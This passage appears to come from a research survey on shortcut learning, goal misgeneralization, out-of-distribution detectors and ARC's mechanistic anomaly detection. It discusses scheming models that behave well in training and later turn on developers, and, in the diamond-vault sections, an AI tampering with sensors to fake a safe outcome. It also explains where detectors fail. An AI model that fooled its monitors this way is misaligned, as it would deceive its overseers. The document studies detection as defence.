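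However, the blur test does not establish that the network memorised the exceptions. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves coarse structure and colour, so it would also change the answer if the network recognised the exceptions by details of the bird. The experiment used one dataset, Waterbirds, and one training run. Its results may not hold in other cases, because Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best remedies on one benchmark can do poorly on another.

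### An agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

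Moving the coin changes which screens the agent sees but not which actions earn the reward, so covariate shift is the closest of the four categories. Unlike the Waterbirds training set, the training levels contained no exceptions, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same rewards.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, so the agent had two different shortcuts. These tests show what the outputs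 depend on, but not how the agent computes them.

Success rates alone can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The difference could be because the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

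Randomising the coin's position in just 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it. Yet Waterbirds networks keep using the background even though it doesn't match the bird in 5 per cent of training images. This may be because Waterbirds has only 240 such images, few enough to memorise, whereas a program generates a great variety of CoinRun levels.

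### Finding the shortcut before it breaks

Since the model relies on the shortcut from the start, a developer could look for it in the weights before deployment. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, do this with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. They add a final layer in which each class starts with the vector for its name, train that layer, and measure how far each class has moved towards unrelated concepts. For class k and concept c, the score is

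w_k · M(c) − the smallest w_k′ · M(c) of any class k′

where w_k is the trained vector for the class and M(c) is CLIP's vector for the concept. A high score means that the concept favours class k much more than some other class.

For "fire truck", one of the concepts this method found was "firemen". The researchers generated 1,000 pictures of peafowl and 1,000 of peafowl with firemen. A version of CLIP trained on ImageNet classified every picture in the first set correctly. In the second set, it classified 5.3 per cent correctly and 93.4 per cent as "fire truck", although none of the pictures contained a fire truck. A separately trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 100 to 30.1 per cent on the same pictures. Firemen and peafowl rarely appear together, so these figures measure how strong the shortcut is, not how often it causes errors in practice.

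The method also worked on Waterbirds when the training data contained no exceptions. Păduraru and colleagues removed them and penalised the final layer for favouring one class on the suspect concepts. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst combination from 43.2 to 57.9 per cent. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it raised accuracy only from 9.6 to 10.4 per cent.

The weights show what the model relies on, but not whether it should rely on it. Păduraru and colleagues use a language model and a dictionary of word relations to discard concepts that belong to a class, and treat the rest as possible shortcuts. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the change in a network's weights during fine-tuning is enough to identify a spurious factor. The guarantee fails when the factor is naturally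 related to the task. Here too, the weights alone are not enough, and the paper recommends that people inspect the main directions of change and judge whether they are spurious.

Labelled examples offer a more direct test. *UNMASK* (2026) selects texts that contain a suspicious cue but have a different label from the one the cue suggests. If a classifier predicts the suggested label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue, it may be using the cue as a shortcut.

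### Should a detector stay silent?

When backgrounds become random in the toy model, half the answers are wrong, but a detector of new mechanisms correctly flags nothing because the model still uses its normal mechanism and takes every answer from b. A camel on pasture produces exactly the same stored bits as a cow on pasture, so a detector that reads those bits has an AUROC of 0.5 for separating wrong answers from right ones.

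In *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024) argue that exceptions to a shortcut look unusual inside the model. They train a network with a loss function that strengthens its reliance on the shortcut, then fit a separate anomaly detector to the network's features for each labelled class. The detector for cats, for instance, learns the network's features for correctly classified cats and flags cats whose features differ. They then use the flagged images to retrain the network and report state-of-the-art accuracy on three realistic benchmarks.

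Their detectors depend on the true labels. Pastore and colleagues explain that the network misclassifies many exceptions, so the features of those images overlap with those of another class. In the toy model, a camel on pasture stands out among camels but looks exactly like an ordinary cow. Someone who has the label "camel" can see that the answer "cow" is wrong without an anomaly detector. In deployment, a monitor has only the predicted label, so it would compare the camel with the cows. *Let Samples Speak* (2025), which measures each example's distance from the average of its class, also needs labels. Both methods are useful for cleaning up training data, but they do not show that a monitor could catch the same errors in deployment.

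A detector has a better chance if the model represents both features, as the Waterbirds networks seem to. Suppose the toy model also stored s. Its states would show mismatched animals and backgrounds for 5 per cent of trusted inputs and 50 per cent of new ones. If the detector may flag only 1 per cent of trusted inputs and cannot distinguish one mismatch from another, it can flag a fifth of the mismatches, or 10 per cent of the new inputs. If the trusted set contained no mismatches, as in CoinRun, the detector could flag every mismatch in the new inputs.

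Such an alarm would show that the combination is unusual, but not that the model is using a shortcut. A second model that stored the same bits but used only s to answer would trigger the same alarms and still get every picture right.

The closest experimental test uses new classes. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested networks trained on Waterbirds with landscapes that contained no birds. A detector based on distances between features, set to accept 95 per cent of normal inputs, also accepted 69 per cent of these landscapes, but under 1 per cent of images that had neither a bird nor a familiar background. Familiar shortcut features evidently make an input much harder to flag, even when the object is missing.

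### Broken correlations as a test problem

Jenner and colleagues suggest testing mechanistic anomaly detection on broken correlations, as a stand-in for an AI that behaves well in training and later turns against its developers. Most experiments use backdoors, where the model has practised the bad behaviour in training. A scheming model might misbehave without that practice, and a model that relies on a shortcut also fails when the correlation breaks, without having been trained to fail. Keenan and colleagues compared clean, backdoored, adversarial and out-of-distribution images in one network, but did not include broken correlations.

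It is hard to decide which inputs a benchmark for detecting new mechanisms should count as anomalies. If it counts every camel on pasture, a perfect detector of new mechanisms would do no better than chance on the toy model, while a detector of unusual pictures would score well.

Now suppose that a model uses both background and animal, which always matched in training, and answers "cow" when 2b + s is greater than 1.5. On trusted pictures, either feature alone explains the answers, because replacing the other with its average of 0.5 changes none of them. The model wrongly answers "cow" for a camel on pasture, because 2 + 0 exceeds 1.5. The background alone still explains this answer, but the animal alone does not, because replacing the background with its average gives 1 + 0, which is below the threshold.

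ARC's test requires every such explanation to hold, so it would flag this camel. It would not flag the camel in the original toy model, where the animal never influenced the answer. If we swap the weights, the model answers "cow" when 2s + b is greater than 1.5. It then correctly answers "camel" for this picture, but the background no longer explains the answer, so ARC's test flags the picture again.

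## What does a classifier compute on a class it has never seen?

A classifier usually has no output for "none of these", so it must give an object from a new class, such as a dog or a teapot, one of the labels it learned. The object may activate features that belong to a known class, in which case the network confidently gives that class's label by its ordinary mechanism. Or it may activate few features of any known class, so the label depends on whatever weak evidence remains.

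For example, suppose a network distinguishes cats from trucks with three features, each either 0 or 1:

cat score = 3 · fur + 3 · eyes

truck score = 6 · wheels

These scores are called logits. The network converts them into probabilities, and the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(truck score − cat score)).

| Picture | Fur | Eyes | Wheels | Cat score | Truck score | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
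| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Cat with its face hidden | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 95.3% |
| Fur hat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 95.3% |
| Teapot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Cat next to a teapot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Cat on a truck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 50% |

The classifier labels the dog "cat" for the same reason it labels a cat "cat". The teapot's scores tie, so in a real network a slight bias or a weak activation would decide its label. Ordinary "cat" answers do not depend on such small effects, so the teapot is a better candidate for a mechanism-level anomaly than the dog.

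### The familiarity hypothesis

According to the familiarity hypothesis, detectors of new classes respond mainly to the absence of known features, not to the presence of new ones. The network above has no feature for a spout, so a teapot's spout adds nothing to either score. A detector based on this network can flag the teapot only because fur, eyes and wheels are missing.

One common detector, the maximum logit score, flags inputs whose highest class score is low. It would flag the teapot on its own but miss the teapot next to the cat, and it would rate the cat with a hidden face as more unusual than the dog. If the hypothesis is right, real detectors should also miss new objects that appear beside familiar ones and raise false alarms when something hides a familiar object.

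Wang and colleagues found supporting evidence in networks trained on some classes and tested on others. The vector of features just before the final layer was generally larger for known classes than for new ones, as expected if new objects activate fewer learned features. They also recorded the strongest activation at four depths of a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. Activations for the other six classes were similar to those for familiar images in early layers and differed only in later ones. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, which old and new classes share.

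*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) finds that detectors based on a pre-trained network's features consistently miss anomalies made of truly new features, which the network represents poorly. This is more direct evidence than weak activations, which do not prove that the network ignores what is new in a picture. The paper's method also searches the image itself for parts that the familiar features do not explain. Combining the two approaches reduced missed anomalies by up to 40 per cent on difficult benchmarks, so the pictures contained evidence of novelty that familiarity-based scores did not capture.

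### The questions that detectors answer

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scoring rules cannot fix this weakness. A detector is supposed to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors instead check whether the input's features lie far from those seen in training, and logit-based detectors check whether the model is uncertain which known label to assign.

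The standard feature-based score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

score(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the feature vector of input x, μ_c is the average feature vector for class c, and Σ describes how features vary around these averages. Dividing by Σ gives less weight to directions in which the features vary widely.

Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95 per cent accuracy. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because training had not required the network to tell them apart.

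A detector might fail because the features contain no usable difference between familiar and new classes, or because it weighs the features badly. One test for separating these causes uses an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled features from both familiar and new images. A real detector has no labelled examples of the new classes. The "irreducible error" is the gap between the oracle's AUROC on images it wasn't trained on and a perfect score of 1.

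One of their tests used photographs of new classes from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023). The irreducible error was above 5 per cent even for the largest network, which had been pre-trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle uses only a flat boundary through the features of one layer. A curved boundary or an earlier layer might separate more of the images.

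The rest of the detector's error came largely from irrelevant features. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to directions chosen with knowledge of the new images raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on a collection of textures and on one from the nature site iNaturalist. Choosing the right directions would therefore require knowing in advance which new classes will appear.

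Logit-based detectors also flag some familiar inputs and miss some unfamiliar ones. The simplest, maximum softmax probability, flags an input if its highest class probability is low. In the cat-and-truck example, it would flag the cat on the truck, even though both objects are familiar, and pass the dog. Real networks make similar errors. Many ImageNet photographs have several correct labels, and the logit-based scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence as for real trucks.

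Li and colleagues measured how often such errors occur by setting each detector to accept 95 per cent of familiar images and calculating the share of new-class images it also accepted. Across 14 models and three collections, maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5 per cent on average, and three other logit-based scores each accepted more than 60 per cent. On ImageNet-OOD, the figure was 83 to 86 per cent for a small network and 45 to 56 per cent for the largest, depending on the score.

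Their evidence from language is weaker. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95 per cent of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a collection based on image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift. Accepting the pairs is therefore a mistake only if the model labels them incorrectly.

### Training on examples of the unknown

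Outlier exposure tries to prevent confident errors by showing the network unrelated images during training and rewarding it for being uncertain about them:

loss = E[CE(prediction on a training image, its label)] + α · E[CE(prediction on an outlier, equal probabilities)]

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target, and α sets how much the outliers count. Li and colleagues applied the method to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also lowered accuracy by over 10 per cent on covariate-shifted images of the known classes. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images.

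The benefit of outlier exposure also depends on the choice of outliers. Wang and colleagues found that it raised the average AUROC of the maximum logit score from 0.94 to 0.99 on six datasets when the known classes came from CIFAR-10. On larger new-class benchmarks, it lowered the average from 0.84 to 0.81 with one set of outliers and lowered it further with another. They attribute the gain with CIFAR-10 to the outliers resembling the test images in the network's features, which is hard to arrange for a benchmark with many varied classes.

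An explicit "other" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Another approach is to model the familiar data and flag inputs with a low probability density p(x). By Bayes' rule, however, the chance that an input is new depends on the ratio p(x | new)/p(x | familiar), and the familiar data determine only the denominator. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and new values one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. An exact model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, giving an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, flags only high values and has an AUROC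 of 0.92.

### The case for current detectors

Li and colleagues conclude that detecting semantic shift from a standard classifier's features or logits is "often not a sensible objective whatsoever". They want developers to decide whether a model should handle a shift or report it, and they call for new methods that directly estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution.

To guarantee better results than chance, such methods would also need assumptions about which other distributions matter. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that this holds for any method. Current detectors assume that new classes lack familiar features, which is often true. Yang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.80 across 13 networks for maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-OOD.

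Pre-training on many classes also helps, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because it gives the network more features for distinguishing new objects. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because some of their best-performing models were trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, so their training data already included the "new" classes.

Uncertainty can also be the right thing to measure for catching wrong answers. Yang and colleagues tested how well detectors separate correctly classified images from misclassified and new-class ones. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.87, higher than all eight newer methods.

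These points are good reasons to use current detectors as imperfect warnings, but they do not help with the dogs that the three-class network confused with cats. Like the horses in the four-bit model, those dogs are represented inside the network almost identically to a known class and get their label in the normal way, so a detector of new mechanisms should not flag them. The 0.537 AUROC shows a failure to detect new classes, but it is little evidence about whether the detector could recognise an unusual mechanism.

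### Do near and far track the mechanism?

If similar classes activate the same features, unfamiliar classes should be harder to detect when they are close to the training classes. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024). They measured it with photographs of plants and animals, using the biological family tree as a scale of distance. They trained one set of networks on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species, then tested them on unfamiliar species from one to seven steps away. One step means another species in the same genus, and seven steps means plants and fungi. The networks started from random weights, so they could not have seen the test species in earlier training.

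With the maximum logit score, the AUROC for the nearest species was 0.68 for birds and 0.75 for insects. Detection generally improved with distance, but plants and fungi were harder to detect than animals that were a step closer. Lang and colleagues suggest that this is because plants often appeared in the background of the bird and insect photographs used to train the networks. Landscapes without birds were hard to flag for a similar reason when Ming, Yin and Li tested networks trained on Waterbirds.

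The maximum logit score did best for near species, while disagreement among five separately trained networks did best for the most distant ones. This partly qualifies an argument by Li and colleagues, who point out that uncertainty about a model's weights disappears as the training data grow, although new classes continue to exist. With limited data, disagreement between networks can still be useful.

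Lang and colleagues also changed which features the networks learned. To discourage features that related species share, they penalised those that identify broad groups, such as a bird's family, while still training the networks to recognise individual species. For the new bird species nearest to the known ones, the AUROC of a single network rose from 0.68 to 0.70, and new species moved away from their closest known relatives in the network's feature space. Detection of more distant classes got worse. The gain is small, but it supports the view that near classes are hard to detect because they share features with known ones.

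However, the distance between a new class and the training classes does not reliably indicate which mechanism the model will use. Dogs are ordinarily considered very different from automobiles and trucks, yet one network classified them as trucks with high confidence. Li and colleagues also found that detectors for ImageNet models did no better than chance on a class of striped textures, which is far from the training classes and contains no objects. ImageNet includes zebras and tigers, so the stripes may have activated features that the models use for those animals, though they did not test this explanation.

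An input's distance from the training data can also vary by layer. When Wang and colleagues ran photographs of house numbers through a network trained on CIFAR-10, its early activations were very different from those on familiar images, but its later activations were more similar. A distant input can therefore produce unusual activations in early layers and still activate the familiar features that determine the label.

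Whether a class is new can depend on what the network learned. Yang and colleagues consider a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles. It may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat would be an animal in an unfamiliar form. They call such cases "semantically-grounded covariate shift" and excluded them from ImageNet-OOD. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but it also removes many of the cases in which a new class would reuse the normal mechanism completely.

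### Which shift do detectors respond to?

OpenOOD, a widely used set of benchmarks, divides datasets of new classes into those near to and those far from the training data. This division mixes the effect of new objects with the effect of new image styles. ImageNet-OOD and the Semantic Shift Benchmark are designed to change only the classes.

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from 31,807 images in 637 classes. They selected the images from the larger collection that supplied the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, so both sets came from the same collection process. They removed all living things, whose labels overlap inconsistently, and spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could visually distinguish from the known ones.

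They then tested whether detectors rank these new-class photographs as more anomalous than images of known classes. The table gives the average AUROC over 13 networks for four of the nine detectors. ViM combines features with logits, and the nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to the closest training examples in feature space.

| Detector | New classes against ordinary photographs | Against corrupted photographs | Against artistic renditions | Against sketches |
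|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Maximum logit | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| ViM | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually gives the wrong image the higher anomaly score. ViM ranked a photograph of a new class as more anomalous than a sketch of a known one in only 32 per cent of pairs. One newer detector had beaten maximum softmax probability by 5.5 percentage points on an earlier benchmark whose images came from a different source, but no detector beat it by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD.

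An out-of-distribution detector can flag a changed input even when the classifier's label stays the same. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the network still labelled it correctly, with its confidence falling from nearly 100 per cent to 98. The detector ViM had scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99 per cent of the images in ImageNet-OOD, but it scored the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62 per cent of them.

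On networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class, the detectors tended to score blurred images as anomalous and noisy ones as familiar, and they performed around chance on ImageNet-OOD. A detector can therefore respond to blur or noise even when no learned mechanism has changed. Flagging a change in style can still be useful, because networks often misclassify sketches. Maximum softmax probability still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 when sketches of known classes were included.

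The Semantic Shift Benchmark splits new classes into easy and hard ones according to their similarity to the known classes. Wang and colleagues tested the maximum logit score on it and on two covariate shifts:

| Test | Easy new classes | Hard new classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Birds | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Cars | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Aircraft | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The same score detected artistic renditions of known ImageNet classes with an AUROC of 0.87, which was higher than for new ImageNet classes, but its AUROC for corrupted photographs was lower, at 0.68. The claim that detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift therefore holds for only some changes of style.

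### Grading the shift

A single alarm does not show whether to clean the input, collect examples of a new class or do nothing. Tian and colleagues therefore split one measure of confidence into two parts. A logit depends on the length of the feature vector f and on its angle φ_i to the weight vector w_i of class i, so the gap between the highest logit and the average logit is

‖f‖ · ( max_i ‖w_i‖ cos φ_i − average of ‖w_i‖ cos φ_i over all classes )

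They score covariate shift by the first factor, the length, and new classes by the second, which depends on the angles. For testing, they divided the CIFAR-100 classes into ten groups by how far their names are in meaning from the names of the CIFAR-10 classes. But the two factors are unlikely to separate the shifts cleanly, because Wang and colleagues found that new classes also produce shorter feature vectors.

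Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that a single score loses much of the information about how an image is unfamiliar. Standard detectors for CIFAR-10 separated familiar images well from several kinds of unfamiliar ones, including flipped pictures, handwritten digits and butterflies. But the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily, and using them to identify the kind was much less accurate.

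They also prove that if a score gives the same value to different inputs, as almost any score does, then some different input distributions produce the same distribution of scores. In the cat-and-truck example, the cat with a hidden face and the fur hat both have a maximum logit of 3. A set of such cats and a set of such hats would therefore get the same scores from the detector, although the first is covariate shift and the second is semantic shift.

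DISC uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It compares images at many noise levels using several measures of similarity, producing a list of numbers instead of a single score. One measure detected flipped images and black patches, while another better distinguished image collections. DISC matched or surpassed leading detectors at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and it could also classify the kind of shift.

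A longer list of numbers reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it, because the same proof applies to any summary that gives different images the same values. DISC also relies on its own diffusion model and does not examine the classifier. It might correctly identify a dog as a new kind of object without showing that the classifier used its normal cat features to label the dog.

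## When does an unusual reason signal a problem?

A classifier that labels a dog "cat" because of its fur and eyes makes a mistake, but for the same reason it usually labels images "cat". A model can also produce a familiar output for a new reason, which may be an attack or a sensible response to a situation the trusted data did not cover. ARC's proposal for mechanistic anomaly detection includes a rule for finding new reasons, but the rule alone cannot distinguish harmful reasons from useful ones.

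### The diamond in the vault

ARC's standard example is a vault that holds a diamond and several cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show after an AI takes a given series of actions to protect the diamond. The owner wants actions that keep the diamond in the vault, but a robber, or the AI itself, could make the cameras show the diamond even after it is gone. The diamond stands for anything that people can check only through instruments. In his interview with Filan, Xu says it is a metaphor for a human who is happy, healthy and alive.

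Video of a diamond that looks safe has a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels must fit together, the views from different cameras must be consistent, and the image must stay constant over time. If the model often predicts this pattern on trusted data, ARC expects the pattern to have an explanation, perhaps that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but that explanation no longer applies because the picture now depends on how well the robber copied the diamond.

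### The ε rule

In full, the ARC test applied earlier to cows and camels has four steps:

1. People assemble trusted data in which the diamond appears safe. They choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of cases they think could be due to tampering or another bad reason.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation π for why the model so often predicts a safe-looking diamond on these data.
3. The algorithm considers sub-explanations of π, each of which keeps some of its mechanisms and ignores the others. A sub-explanation is "plausibly good" if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour.
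4. When a new input arrives, the algorithm searches for a plausibly good sub-explanation that fails to explain the output. If it finds one, it flags the input.

If bad mechanisms together account for at most ε of the behaviour, the set of all good mechanisms explains at least 1 − ε of it, so it is one of the plausibly good sets. If every plausibly good set explains a new output, the good mechanisms therefore explain it too. This holds even if we don't know which mechanisms are bad.

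In the simplest case, there are N separate reasons with probabilities p₁ to p_N on the trusted data, and each output has exactly one reason. A set S is plausibly good if

sum of p_k over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε) · (p₁ + … + p_N)

Suppose reason j produced the new output. The largest set without j contains all the other reasons, and it is plausibly good exactly when j's share is no more than ε. The rule therefore reduces to a threshold:

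flag the input if p_j / (p₁ + … + p_N) ≤ ε

This catches every bad reason, but it also flags any good reason that is equally rare. If a model has a thousand ordinary mechanisms and ε is one in a billion, false alarms affect at most one in a million inputs like the trusted ones.

In ARC's extreme case of a billion equally common mechanisms, each has a share of one in a billion. If ε is also one in a billion, leaving out any one mechanism still gives a plausibly good set, so the test would flag every ordinary input. ARC describes false positives on familiar data as mild and manageable, which fits the model with a thousand mechanisms but not the one with a billion.

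Halving ε would remove all these alarms, but people would then have to guarantee that tampering is even rarer in the trusted data. In this simple case, the rule separates good reasons from bad ones perfectly only if all the bad reasons together are rarer than the rarest good one. ARC also suggests having the AI vary its plans so that different reasons occur about as often as they did in the trusted data.

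The test also needs limits on what counts as a sub-explanation. ARC wants the choice of sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum. If a sub-explanation could accept or reject individual cases, it could always single out the new input, and the test would be meaningless.

A talk on ARC's approach, *Heuristic Arguments*, describes how this might work on a real network. The algorithm would find features of the activations that causally explain why the model performs well on trusted data, then look for outliers in those features. One such feature might be the product of three activations. Checking only these features should avoid some false alarms. In the cow-and-camel model, for example, the algorithm would ignore the tint because it never affects an answer.

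### When the new reason is a good one

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted data. In deployment, it can appear safe for three reasons:

| What happened | Is the diamond there? | Share of trusted data | Result of the ε rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | Yes | 100% | Pass |
| A new defence stopped a robber | Yes | 0 | Flag |
| Someone tampered with the sensors | No | 0 | Flag |

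The new defence and the tampering both combine an unusual input with an unusual mechanism. Both have a share of zero, so the rule flags both for any ε. An ordinary distribution shift, such as the arrival of robbers, can therefore cause alarms that measuring mechanisms more accurately will not remove, because the mechanisms really are new. To accept the defence and reject the tampering, the test needs information about which new mechanisms people want.

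In a comment on ARC's post, Vaniver argued that the important cases usually involve wanting something to happen for an unusual reason. For example, a new cancer drug cannot cure a patient "for the normal reason" if nothing has cured that cancer before. Paul Christiano, who wrote the post, replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but need not stay healthy for the normal reason. Likewise, the diamond should appear on camera because it is there, but it can be there for any reason.

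Restricting a test to one part of the causal chain is difficult. Filan imagined a case where the AI can keep the diamond only by beating the devil at chess, which it has never had to think about before. Xu suggested testing only how the model predicts an action's consequences and checks for a diamond, leaving out how the AI chose the action. Filan pointed out that developers would have to find these parts inside a trained network or build the network with separate parts. Xu conceded that this version of the plan was not particularly plausible.

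Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommends a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who is more pessimistic. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. He doubts that any boundary would class this defence as normal and tampering as anomalous. He reports that others at ARC also expected false alarms, but only when something outlandish happened, whereas he thinks a slightly different type of drill might be enough to cause one. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful yet, because nobody has a working algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

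### Two sensors and their common cause

ARC's proposed remedy uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody steals the diamond, or if a new defence protects it, the camera and the plate both give the right reading because the diamond is there. If a robber tampers with both, the two readings have separate causal histories at least as far back as the tampering. ARC proposes to identify "the diamond is safe" as the earliest point where the two histories meet on trusted data.

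Xu illustrates this with numbers. Suppose the diamond is present half the time, so each of the two sensors reads "diamond" 50 per cent of the time. If the sensors were independent, both would read "diamond" 25 per cent of the time, but they do so 50 per cent of the time. The diamond's presence explains nearly all of this agreement, because if each sensor independently misfires once in a thousand readings, both misfire together only once in a million.

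The revised test looks for a sub-explanation that meets three conditions:

- It explains at least 1 − ε of the sensors' agreement on trusted data.
- It explains each sensor's reading separately on the new input.
- It does not explain why both sensors read "diamond" on the new input.

If such a sub-explanation exists, the test flags the input. The last two conditions can both hold, even though two readings that each have an explanation would seem to need no further one. The explanations that ARC has in mind track averages and correlations, so they can explain each reading separately and leave out the link that makes the two occur together.

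Xu illustrates the test with a model that predicts the effects of five levers, each of which costs $1 to flip. Levers 1 to 3 together build a wall that stops a robber. Levers 4 and 5 switch on the first and second sensors, whether or not the diamond is there. A search for the cheapest way to make both sensors read "diamond" would choose levers 4 and 5 for $2 over the wall for $3.

To explain each sensor reading after the wall goes up, a sub-explanation must include the fact that the wall kept the diamond safe. It must also include the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors, because that link explains almost all the agreement in the trusted data. Together, these also explain the agreement on the new input, so the test doesn't flag the wall. With levers 4 and 5, a sub-explanation can include each lever's effect on its own sensor but omit the coincidence of both being on,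 which was too rare in the trusted data to matter. This leaves the agreement unexplained, so the test flags the plan.

ARC suggests a similar experiment in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In the trusted data, one moving pattern, called a glider, crosses a sensor at (25, 25) and reaches another at (75, 75) exactly 200 steps later. The detector must distinguish this from two separate gliders that happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

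### Where the remedy may fail

A plan to tamper with both sensors is a common cause of the two readings. Filan suggested to Xu that "the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond" would explain why they agree. Xu replied that an explanation must include the physical steps the AI took to get that result, and that these steps still affect the two sensors separately. He admitted that he found this part of the theory confusing.

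The common cause might also be something other than the diamond, such as a fake with the right look and weight. Like the diamond, the fake would be a single object that affects both the camera and the plate, so two sensors might not be enough to detect it. ARC expects the real world to provide many more relationships that could help.

Sensor improvements cause a different problem. Filan noted that an AI doing its job well might make electronics more reliable or help people notice more, which could change how sensor readings are correlated. Xu suggested making such changes slowly. If the owner adds a sixth camera, they can use the first five to confirm that the diamond is safe while collecting a new trusted set with all six.

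Matolcsi describes a related proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions may let the robber steal the diamond, but all the cameras will still show that it is gone. If half of a tampering plan is deleted, however, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. Inconsistent predicted camera readings for some subset of the actions would therefore reveal tampering.

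Matolcsi finds the idea of deleting actions clever but has several doubts. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets, so checking them all quickly becomes impossible, although he expects that a more efficient search could solve this. An AI could also hire people to tamper with every camera, and if half the hiring steps were deleted, nobody might come. An honest AI could raise a false alarm if the robber is also trying to alter the cameras, because deleting half of its defences would leave some cameras exposed and others protected. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this last weakness and has no solution to it. He also sees little connection between deleting actions and ARC's work on explanations.

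### One output from two mechanisms

Before a detector can judge a new mechanism, it has to notice it. ARC proposes testing this on outputs that a language model might naturally produce in more than one way, including these three:

| Output | One mechanism | Another mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story screams | The model represents the character as scared | It represents the character as excited |
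| A person gives consistent answers to two forms of a question | The model recognises that the questions are the same | It gives the same answer by coincidence |
| One event occurs at 12:03pm and another at 12:04pm | The model represents them as a minute apart | It represents the second as scheduled almost exactly 24 hours after the first |
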